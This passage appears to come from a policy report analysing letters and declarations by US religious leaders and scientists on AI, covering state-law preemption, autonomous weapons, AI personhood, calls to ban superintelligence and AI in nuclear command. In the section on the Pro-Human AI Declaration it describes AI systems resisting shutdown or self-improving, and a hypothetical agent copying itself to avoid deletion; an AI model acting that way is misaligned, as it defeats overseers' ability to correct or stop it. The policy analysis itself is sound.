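The signers also cited warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman that AI would take jobs in most industries, and added that nearly all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. They hoped the government was doing everything it could to keep "nefarious actors" from using AI to harm the American way of life.

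The signers suggested that Trump convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Its members would include people of faith, ethicists and others whose main concern was not commercial. Christianity Daily reported that Moore wanted it to be "non-partisan and merit-based" and independent of lobbyists. Such a council could advise the president against a project, but it could not stop a developer from training the machines that the signers opposed.

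### Whether America can win the race without building the machine

The signers expected some readers to suspect them of wanting to hold America back, so they wrote that the country had to win the AI race: "There is no alternative. We must win." They added that this must not be a victory at any cost, though whether the two aims are compatible depends on what the race is for.

If the goal is useful AI, the demands are reasonably compatible. The United States could lead the world in medical research, manufacturing and translation while refusing to build an autonomous superintelligence, much as a country can lead in biotechnology without making new pathogens. The sentence about tools and machines supports this reading, and Tegmark had urged almost the same distinction on the Catholic Church. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice because developers build their tools and their more autonomous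 agents from the same general models. A company told to improve its tools as fast as possible will therefore improve its agents too.

Perrigo pointed out, however, that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI first. In such a race, the United States would win by building the kind of system that the signers did not want anyone to build before people could control it. The demands would then conflict unless someone first learned to control such a system. The words "nobody knows how to control" allow for this, since the objection would lapse once researchers had a reliable method. But a country racing to build AGI first has little time to develop one.

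The hard case is a Chinese developer about to build an uncontrollable machine. A signer who expects the machine to escape its makers has no reason to copy it, because the country that builds it would lose along with everyone else. But a signer who expects it to give China a decisive military advantage before anything goes wrong has a strong reason to build one first, and "We must win" seems to support that. "Not at any cost" suggests the opposite but doesn't specify what cost would be too high.

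A verifiable agreement between the two countries would remove most of the conflict. The signers instead asked for a council, which left the hardest question to its future members. This makes the letter's argument incomplete, but it was perhaps a shrewd way to approach that White House. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had warned that regulation would threaten America's position in the race, and he would have had little patience with a proposal to leave it. Moore's own view was closer to the administration's than to FLI's. He wanted the United States to innovate faster than any other country so that it and its allies would "dominate this new age", though he listed "uncontrollable machines" among the risks to measure and manage.

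Neither Perrigo nor Fox News reported a reply from the White House. Two months later the administration published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race*. The plan recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which the signers would presumably have welcomed, but it set no limit on building smarter-than-human machines and created no council of clergy and ethicists.

### The fight over state laws in 2025

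The day after Moore and Rodriguez launched their letter, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that drew faith leaders into a more conventional dispute. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI systems for the next decade, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations*. Overriding state laws with a federal law or order on the same subject is called preemption. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the provision would have removed many existing rules without replacing them.

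On 23 June the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers of Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI regulation. The members objected in particular to a plan to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept regulating AI: "That is not policy—it is coercion." On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

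Federal preemption of state AI laws came up again in November. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was trying to put it into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 18 November Trump called for "one Federal Standard". JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that a draft executive order was also circulating that would create a task force to challenge state AI laws.

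The faith leaders wrote to the same four congressional leaders on 24 November. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published, reuses most of the June text but omits the passage on broadband and adds a complaint about slipping the measure into a must-pass bill. The Word & Wisdom coalition led the effort. It was almost certainly the same group as in June under an English name, since logos and sofia are Greek for "word" and "wisdom", and eleven of the twelve entries in the June signature list reappear in November.

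Forty-six people and one organisation signed the letter. MacKenzie reported 43 signers in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, which matches the number of signature lines with a person's name, but three of those lines name two people each. Nineteen of the signers are rabbis. Others include Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals; Mat Staver, who founded the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel; two directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government; and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies. Abdullah Antepli, the only imam who signed the June letter, did not sign this one, and neither did any other imam.

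The signers gave as much space to the US Constitution as to religion. They argued that the Founders meant the federal government to share power with the states, and that states often try out policies the whole country later adopts. A ban on state AI laws, they said, would shut "communities of faith and conscience" out of decisions about schools, courts, hospitals and homes. They supported a strong federal framework as long as it did not displace state law. The abuses they listed were predatory digital environments for children, sexual images made without consent, and opaque algorithms that exploit workers. They did not mention AGI, loss of control or extinction. They wrote, "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it," and said they were not asking Congress to halt progress.

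This helps explain how Liberty Counsel's founder and so many rabbis could sign the same letter. They only had to agree on who should write AI laws, since a conservative signer could expect one kind of law from Texas and a liberal signer could expect another from California.

The request still bore on catastrophic risk, because a broad federal preemption measure could have overridden a law California had enacted that September. The law required the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which publicised the letter, is a nonprofit focused on AI safety, so it had this reason to care about preemption in addition to those the clergy gave. Its announcement cited a poll in which Americans opposed adding preemption to the defence bill by three to one. The poll was published by Toscano's employer,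 the Institute for Family Studies, which was a party to the dispute.

Negotiators released the final defence bill on 7 December without a preemption clause, as the signers had asked. Four days later Trump signed an executive order with the same aim as the clause. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and deny some broadband money to states that had them. In June, faith leaders had called a broader version of this funding threat coercion. The order couldn't repeal state laws, so they stayed in force, but states faced possible lawsuits and loss of funds. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave state protections for children in place. Child safety had been first on the faith leaders' list, though many other groups had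 pressed for it too.

The faith leaders' effect on the result in Congress is hard to separate from that of other opponents. More than 290 state lawmakers sent their own letter on the same day, and state attorneys general sent another. When Representative Doris Matsui (2025) and her colleagues wrote against preemption two days later, they listed faith groups among the many opponents of the earlier moratorium. Toscano helps run the Faith Family Technology Network, a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders. Its members also wrote and circulated letters against preemption and worked privately with the team behind Steve Bannon's podcast, Chow reported. Bannon's audience included Republican voters whom a liberal rabbi would not have reached by signing a letter.

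### Who decides to kill

The letter of 17 April 2026 deals only with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Twenty people wrote to the chairs and senior minority members of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees (Roger Wicker, Jack Reed, Mike Rogers and Adam Smith) to ask Congress to set legal limits on these weapons.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic had brought the subject into the news. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated against the company in February and March (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

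The signers called themselves "shepherds of our communities", but only seven of the twenty are identifiable as clergy: six rabbis and a Catholic monsignor. The rest are mostly academics and nonprofit leaders. Brian Boyd signed as FLI's liaison to US faith groups, and Glen Weyl as a co-founder of the Faith Family Technology Network. Twelve of the twenty had also signed the November letter on preemption. Kim and Staver, who gave that letter much of its weight among conservatives, did not sign this one. Axios first reported the letter, and Rocco announced it for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*.

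The text that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published contains two arguments against letting a machine decide to kill. The practical argument is that AI systems "falter in unfamiliar circumstances" and may misidentify a target or misread a situation. Better systems would weaken this objection, and the heading above it, "Today's AI is not ready to make life-or-death decisions", leaves open the possibility that future AI could be ready. The moral argument is that a machine can't grasp the gravity of ending a life, so delegating the decision is wrong even if the machine chooses the right target. Someone who accepts this has no reason to change position when accuracy improves. The moral argument is also more distinctively religious, though a secular reader could share it.

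Their request is the most specific in the five documents. They asked that before the military strikes any target an AI recommends, a human review the decision, check that the laws of war allow it and expressly approve the strike. The request covers ordinary strikes where software only proposed the target, as well as fully autonomous weapons. The signers allowed for emergencies and for systems such as missile defence, where any delay is dangerous. They did not say how long the reviewer must spend or what information the reviewer must have, so an officer who quickly approves a long queue of recommendations could comply without exercising much judgment.

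The signers also explained why they wanted a statute when Pentagon policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment". They called the phrase ill-defined and noted that the defense secretary could change the policy without asking Congress. Soon afterward, on 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive containing that policy.

Reed, one of the four people they had written to, introduced a bill with Senator Chris Coons on 8 June, and the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of it in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to Liang, the draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. This would keep the phrase the signers had criticised but make it harder for a defense secretary to discard. The committee also partly defined the phrase by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual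 control. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee did not require a person to authorise each strike, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

A separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, came closer to what the faith leaders had asked for. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced it on 17 July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) mentioned the faith leaders' letter. The bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use. Oversight alone would meet that requirement, and it can mean watching a system that acts by itself, whereas the signers had asked for approval every time. The bill goes further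 than the letter by requiring commanders, for five years, to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, which would make it harder to approve a recommendation without scrutiny. It exempts missile defence, as the signers had allowed.

It is hard to credit the letter with any of these texts, because several other senators introduced bills on military AI in the same weeks. Security and AI experts also wrote to Congress in June, echoing Vice President J. D. Vance's call for tighter restrictions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*. It is safer to say that the faith leaders asked for something Congress was ready to discuss. Months after the committees had finished their drafts of the 2027 defence bill, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military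 Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to add robust limits to it.

### A statement against AI as a legal person

"Against Personhood for AI", published on 8 December 2026, has no named addressee. Its signers were responding to debates in Argentina and Delaware over proposals to grant legal personhood to AI-run companies. Most of America's largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, so a change in its company law would have effects well beyond the state.

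The Faith Family Technology Network organised the statement. *Several US bishops protest legal 'personhood' for AI* (Christian, 2026) reported that the Institute for Family Studies sponsors the network. The number of signers is uncertain. Catholic World Report's *Archbishops, Catholic leaders sign letter rejecting 'AI personhood'* (2026) counted nearly 150, while Crossmap News' *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026), summarising an article in the Christian magazine WORLD, gave more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders. Both reports appeared on the day the statement was published. More people may have signed during the day, or the outlets may have counted differently.

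The statement has the most senior Catholic signatories of the five documents. Fifteen Catholic bishops signed, according to Catholic Culture's *15 US bishops sign statement against personhood for AI*. They include the archbishops of San Francisco and Denver, and Bishop Michael Olson of Fort Worth, who sits on the US bishops' AI task force. Jewish, Protestant and Muslim leaders also signed, as did people close to the industry, including OpenAI staff and Paolo Carozza, co-chair of the board that reviews Meta's content decisions.

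The signers called AI personhood a "category error". They argued that imitating human traits does not make an AI system a person, and that such systems are "made, not born" and have no rights. They wrote that personhood belongs to living beings, and that many of their traditions trace it to an immortal soul or a "divinely-inspired breath of life".

The signers' argument about what a person is doesn't fully address the proposals, which concern company law. Courts have long treated corporations as legal persons that can own property, make contracts and face lawsuits, without supposing that they have souls. Someone could accept everything the signers say about the breath of life and still think that an AI-run company should be able to sign a lease. The religious argument rules out treating an AI as having human rights, but to oppose the narrower proposals, the signers also needed to show that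 bad consequences would follow.

Faith leaders signed a letter opposing legal personhood for AI, and Gazeta do Povo's *Religiões assinam carta contra personalidade jurídica para inteligência artificial* (2026) summarised several dangers they named. Technology firms could escape responsibility for harm their systems cause. Romantic relationships with robots could lose their stigma, and human intimacy and family ties could decline faster. If intelligence alone became the test of personhood, people with mental disabilities might come to seem less than persons.

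The point about responsibility bears most directly on company law. Supporters of the proposals could reply that legal status gives victims something to sue. That helps only if the AI-run company has money, and a developer could create one with very little and let it take the blame. The worry about disability is less direct, because it depends on a technical status for companies changing how people judge one another.

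This list omits loss of control, although the argument was already available. A month earlier, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) had called AI personhood unjustified and disastrous and devoted a section to losing control of AI. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which promoted an earlier declaration of 33 principles with a supporting quotation from Toscano. That declaration also objected to AI personhood and, as worded in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, called for prohibiting superintelligence for now. The December organisers made the item about human uniqueness into a separate statement that both bishops and OpenAI employees could sign. Argentina and Delaware were still debating their proposals when the statement came out, so it has no outcome yet.

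### Which fears came with a workable request

| Document | Catastrophe | Present or nearer harm | Request a government could enact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Donelan, 2023 | Only "arguably existential questions" | Commercial interests outweighing social ones; poor understanding of AI | Guidelines and a hearing, but no specific law |
| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | Machines that nobody can control | Lost jobs; malicious use | An advisory council, but no limit on development |
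| Letter on preemption, November 2025 | None | Harm to children and workers; sexual images made without consent | Yes: reject a clause in a bill |
| Letter on weapons, April 2026 | None beyond a general warning not to wait for one | Wrongful killing; decisions without conscience | Yes: require a person to authorise each strike |
| Statement on personhood, December 2026 | None reported | Firms escaping liability; weaker human ties | Yes: turn down the proposals |

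The letters make more specific requests about the smaller dangers. Moore and Rodriguez described the gravest threat but asked only for a committee, whereas those who wrote about weapons proposed a procedure detailed enough for a congressional lawyer to turn into a clause. This is partly because Congress already had a defence bill to amend and a preemption clause to reject. In May 2025 it had no comparable bill on smarter-than-human machines, so the signers of the Trump letter would have had to propose a limit themselves and defend it to a president who wanted faster AI development.

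Coalition size is probably another reason the letters focus on children and the rules of war rather than on forecasts about superintelligence. Endorsing such a forecast would require each signer to take a side in a technical dispute. The preemption letter and the personhood statement were easier still to agree on, because both asked governments not to do something, and people can oppose a measure without agreeing on an alternative.

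The lack of any mention of catastrophe in these texts is weak evidence of what the signers believe. Boyd, for example, signed the weapons letter while working for an organisation that campaigns against extinction risk, and the only sign of this in the letter is the job title beside his name.

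## Joint calls by clergy and scientists to limit AI

Religious leaders accepted much stricter limits on AI when they signed texts with AI researchers. Five such joint texts appeared between September 2025 and July 2026. Four call for a ban on building superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The fifth is mainly about nuclear weapons but also calls for slower AI development.

### The appeal to Pope Leo

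The Vatican's Fratelli Tutti Foundation, which promotes human fraternity, started work on the first text after Leo's election in May 2025. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (Benanti, Bengio and colleagues) lists Father Paolo Benanti as the working group's scientific coordinator and Riccardo Luna, an Italian journalist, as its general coordinator. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark came to Rome that September to write the text with them, while Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari followed the work online. The group presented the appeal on 12 September at the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which Religion News Service (2025) described as Vatican-sponsored.

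In LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), a participant recalls that the drafters argued over commas and the meaning of "superintelligence". The participant describes them as secular scientists, entrepreneurs, activists and lawyers, and mentions only one priest, Benanti. The appeal is therefore religious mainly in its setting and in whom it addressed first.

*Fraternity in the age of AI* sets out eleven principles. It states that building uncontrollable systems is "morally unacceptable and must be legally prohibited", and that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "clear and broad public consent". It also calls for a binding international treaty and an independent institution with power to enforce it. LeggeZero compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency,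 whose inspectors check nuclear sites, and imagined similar inspectors visiting large AI laboratories.

Other principles would deny AI systems legal personhood and forbid them to make life-or-death decisions in war, policing, border control, healthcare or the courts. Read strictly, the second rule would cover an AI device that decides by itself when to shock a patient's heart, though the drafters presumably didn't intend that. The drafters also asserted a right "to live free of AI", which LeggeZero explained could require public services to offer a human alternative.

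Bengio, Hinton and Russell had signed the 2023 warning about extinction, but the appeal does not use the word "extinction". It comes closest when it asks for designs that avoid "catastrophic effects on humans and society", and it gives deception, delusion, addiction and loss of autonomy as examples. It puts more weight on harm that AI was already causing, such as wider inequality and damage to the environment. This may be because the group included both Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist known for her work on present harms, and researchers who fear losing control of future systems.

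### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a much shorter text on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms that date, although FLI's copy of the announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is now dated 27 March 2026.

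The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that governments would lift only after scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in". The first condition matches the September appeal word for word, which Tegmark, FLI's president, had helped write.

Because both conditions must hold, the public could keep the prohibition in place after scientists were satisfied. The signers did not say who would judge either condition, what percentage of scientists would make a broad consensus, or whether "the public" meant Americans or everyone in the world.

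The preamble to the 2025 statement lists concerns about economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, dignity and control, national security risks and, last, "even potential human extinction". The 2023 statement was only about extinction, whereas someone who signed in 2025 could have been thinking mainly about jobs or civil liberties.

The short statement had 32,214 signatures soon after its release, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The religious leaders FLI featured were Benanti, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. They appeared alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

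In May, Moore asked President Trump only for an advisory council. In October he repeated his objection to machines that nobody knows how to control, and this time he backed a prohibition. He called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and unnecessary. Kim warned that a race to build them could undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering. Neither man mentioned extinction in the remarks that FLI published.

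Russell wrote that the signers were asking for adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its developers, might well cause human extinction. He also described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". This description is hard to reconcile with the signed text, which contains the word "prohibition" and requires public support, a condition that even a perfectly safe system could fail to meet.

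Moore's short comment leaves open whether making a superintelligence is immoral in itself or only because it is dangerous. If it is immoral in itself, scientific agreement and public support can't make it right, and a believer who thinks so should want a permanent ban. Requiring that agreement and support makes sense if the only objection is the danger.

### What Americans told the pollsters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a poll with the statement, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), to show that the public already agreed. It surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The poll distinguished "expert-level" from "superhuman" AI, and FLI's headline figure of 64% combines two answers about superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*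 reported that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Transformer disclosed that FLI funds its publisher.

The 34% hold roughly the position in the statement, while the 30% go further and would be a large obstacle to "strong public buy-in" even if researchers solved the problem of control.

The poll also offered reasons for not developing superhuman AI, and a majority of respondents called the risks of extinction and loss of control a "very good reason". People are often more likely to agree with a worry that a pollster suggests than to raise it themselves, so the answer shows acceptance of the argument more than active fear. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that most respondents still expected companies to build superhuman AI.

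About 73% of respondents supported strong regulation, and only 5% favoured the existing unregulated development. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% appears to include everyone who didn't choose unregulated development, even people with no firm opinion.

### Objections from a supporter of faster development

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy, became the statement's most prominent critic. He debated Tegmark in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, where he argued that a prohibition would require a law that defined superintelligence. Many definitions, he said, would cover a system that could solve the outstanding problems of mathematics, speed up science and reason about law better than any lawyer. He thought such a system might pose none of the dangers Tegmark feared.

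Ball next addressed the first condition, arguing that scientists can't learn whether a superintelligence is safe by speculation alone, so somebody has to build at least large parts of one and test it under restrictions. Under a prohibition, only an officially approved group could do this work. It would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball considered a danger too. He also doubted that governments would cooperate enough to enforce a ban.

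Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence. Governments could set safety standards and leave companies to show that their systems met them. He compared this to the rules for medicines, which require trials that measure benefits and side effects, with independent experts deciding whether to approve each drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects, regulators did more than ban medicines that cause missing limbs, because the next dangerous drug might damage the kidneys instead. A very powerful AI system would have to meet a standard for control.

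This answers the problem of definition but changes the proposal. Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system. Drug regulators don't wait for strong public support before they approve a medicine, so the statement's second condition doesn't fit this model. Ball added that aviation regulators check that turbine blades and other parts meet known standards, and never ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane won't crash. Engineers can write those standards because they know a good deal about how engines fail, and nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligence. Ball doubts the analogy for this reason, while Tegmark thinks the lack of knowledge is a reason not to build superintelligence yet.

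Supporters also defended the vagueness. In the exchange that Mowshowitz collected, Tegmark said people could rightly demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child-labour rules are far easier to put into practice. He added that the "until proven safe" part worried him, and that he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply said nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed the drafters included that part to win over people like Ball.

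The statement includes no way to check whether countries comply, and a ban that only American companies observed would help their Chinese rivals. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that rebroadcast the debate, had signed the statement but admitted that a ban in one country carried competitive risks. He noted that the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, had also signed, although one executive can't commit the Chinese government to a ban.

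The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group, gave the most detailed answer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore proposed an agreement, led by both countries, to limit the total number of operations a developer may use to train a model. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

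Inspectors could enforce this because advanced training requires thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Governments would track new chips from the factory and locate existing ones through records, electricity use and intelligence work. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods, because they let developers do more with fewer chips.

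Scher and colleagues conceded that their plan would give up America's technological lead and some useful AI, and that governments did not yet have the will to adopt it. The sentence that signers of the statement agreed on could lead to this plan or to a much milder policy, and the plan is much stricter than some of them probably had in mind. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the proposed limit to train. Moore wanted the country to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools", but the plan would forbid companies to train new models on that scale. Mowshowitz, however, thought that if superintelligence is still some years away, as the critics believe, a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development until then.

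Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, dismissed the statement as a "Stop AI" letter. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had recently rejected talk of existential risk from AI, and David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

### The red line in the Rome Joint Statement

As FLI released its statement, about 40 religious leaders, scholars and technologists were ending a two-day summit in Rome. They signed a Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* dates the signing to 23 October, but Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) includes photographs of it from 22 October, the day of FLI's release. Kim and Moore also signed the joint statement.

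The American Security Foundation organised the summit and the statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025). Tyler Deaton, who founded the American Security Foundation, told Deseret News that AI was "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom". He worried that chatbots would be biased against religions and harm children.

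Most accounts present the Joint Statement as a set of five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. The National Association of Evangelicals adds that the signers wanted independent evaluation of AI systems, protection for children, and safeguards against AI replacing spiritual authorities. The association calls the statement the "Rome Call for AI Ethics", but that is a separate Vatican pledge from 2020, which the signers cited.

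The longer passages in Christian Daily show that they also wanted a kind of ban. They wrote that humanity needs a "collective moral red line" against building superintelligence until "we agree" that it is safe, that people can control it and that the wider public wants it. These conditions are close to FLI's two, and the definition of superintelligence nearly matches the one in FLI's announcement. The drafters had probably seen FLI's wording or worked from a common source.

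The Joint Statement's red line is weaker as a policy than FLI's call for a prohibition, because its signers only said what people must not do. They also gave scientists no role in deciding whether a machine was safe. The statement's "we" might mean governments, believers or humanity, and any of these could make that decision without consulting anyone who understood the machine. The signers' reasons were more openly religious than FLI's, since they based human dignity on creation in God's image and added that people "must refuse to idolize or worship AI".

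The summit's practical work focused instead on how accurately AI models describe religious faith. Gerrit Gong, the Latter-day Saint apostle, introduced a plan for Brigham Young University, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva University to test this. Deaton expected many models to get an F at first, and hoped that believers would then use their power as consumers to make developers improve them. Testing how a chatbot describes Judaism, for example, can't show whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

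Participants met again in Athens in 2026, around the time Leo released his encyclical. They reaffirmed the Joint Statement and launched Moral Compass, a programme to train religious leaders and develop such tests, according to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*. The association's report repeats the five principles but omits the red line.

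### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI's next text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is far longer and contains 33 principles. About 90 days after the Superintelligence statement, a coalition met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026 to approve the principles, which FLI published on 4 March. One is the ban on superintelligence, with its two conditions. Several others deal with loss of control in more practical terms. The declaration says that operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, and that nobody should design an AI system to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It also calls for an independent review of highly autonomous systems before development if it isn't obvious that people can control them.

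A developer could violate some of these rules long before building a superintelligence. An ordinary software agent that copies itself to another computer to avoid deletion would break two of them. This makes the declaration easier to apply than the October statement, because an inspector can test for self-copying without defining superintelligence.

The rest covers monopolies, addictive chatbots, privacy, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Religion has a small part. The signers list faith in the preamble among the human experiences they consider in danger. They also seek to protect freedom of religious practice, and they include faith communities among the relationships that AI should not replace. They do not mention extinction, though they warn in the preamble of "an influential fringe" that favours altering or replacing humanity.

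By December 2026 the declaration had 908 individual signers and 313 organisational ones. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *New Poll* (2026) lists endorsements from Kim, Moore, at least five rabbis, and Father Michael Baggot, who teaches bioethics in Rome. The organisations include Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, the Buddhism & AI Initiative and the American Security Foundation. Faith Matters and the Institute for Family Studies also signed, but both had received FLI grants, so their support is weaker evidence that the idea spread on its own.

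The original version, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), commits signers only to "the spirit" of its list of principles, not to every principle. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, used the same phrase and attached its own demands about work. This latitude helped a teachers' union, Steve Bannon and a Catholic priest sign together. It also means that Baggot's signature, for example, does not show that he wants executives prosecuted.

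FLI tested the principles in a survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February. It asked them to choose between two general approaches. In the first, AI serves people, children are protected, privacy rights are strong and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, progress is fast, lawmakers avoid heavy rules and "markets decide what works". Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%, but someone who cared only about children would have had to choose it, so the result reveals little about any single principle. On a more specific question about superintelligence, 69% agreed with prohibiting development until the two conditions were met, and 9% disagreed. FLI did not present voters with Ball's argument about monopoly or the possible advantage to China.

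Ten days before the poll began, FLI announced an advertising campaign on AI. It planned to spend up to $8 million, according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), and by early March the advertisements were running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

The July 2026 text came from the movement against nuclear weapons. A year earlier, Nobel laureates meeting in Chicago had called for human control over any nuclear decision that involves AI. They also wanted faith-based groups to help press leaders to reduce the nuclear threat, UChicago News reported. The laureates held their 2026 assembly on Vatican property. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and the laureates' group initiated it, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear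 weapons* (2026). More than 200 people took part, including about 30 laureates, leaders from several faiths, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The signatories of the Rome Declaration met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, on 14 and 15 July and signed it at Rome's city hall the next day. The Catholic University of America reported that one of its professors chaired one of the groups that drafted the declaration. The physicist Brian Schmidt said in Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) that the scientists gained a larger audience from their host, because he might reach a million people himself but the pope can reach two billion.

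Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications and people through which a government detects an attack and orders a response. A leader warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide. AI could help by sorting the sensor data faster than any officer, but a false alarm would then also reach the leader faster, perhaps with a recommendation that nobody has time to check. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) warns that AI in these systems leaves little time for human judgement or even replaces it, and that cyberattacks and false information could make a crisis worse.

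The participants demanded that no automated system ever make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. Faith leaders had made a similar request to Congress in April, for human approval of ordinary military strikes. A president who makes the final decision personally can still rely entirely on information from a machine, so the participants also called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into command, control and launch systems. Negotiators would have to decide which uses are reckless and how to verify compliance. Verification would be harder than counting missiles because satellites can't detect software and governments keep their command systems secret.

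On AI itself, the Rome Declaration is milder than the four earlier texts. The participants asked governments and companies to make a "coordinated slowdown" possible through shared methods of verification and testing. They opposed fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, but only where nobody has the means to monitor and halt it. The declaration does not call for a ban on superintelligence or require public consent.

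Less than two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders issued their own appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling its pace. Clarke (2026) called the request vague in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

Of the five texts, the Rome Declaration has the strongest language about survival, and much of it concerns nuclear weapons. It ends with the sentence "Our survival and the survival of future generations are at stake." Churches have talked about nuclear annihilation for decades, and a bishop can add AI to that warning without endorsing any forecast about superintelligence. Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the pope's vicar for Rome, did so at the assembly, insisting that no machine or algorithm belongs at the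 centre of decisions about humanity's survival.

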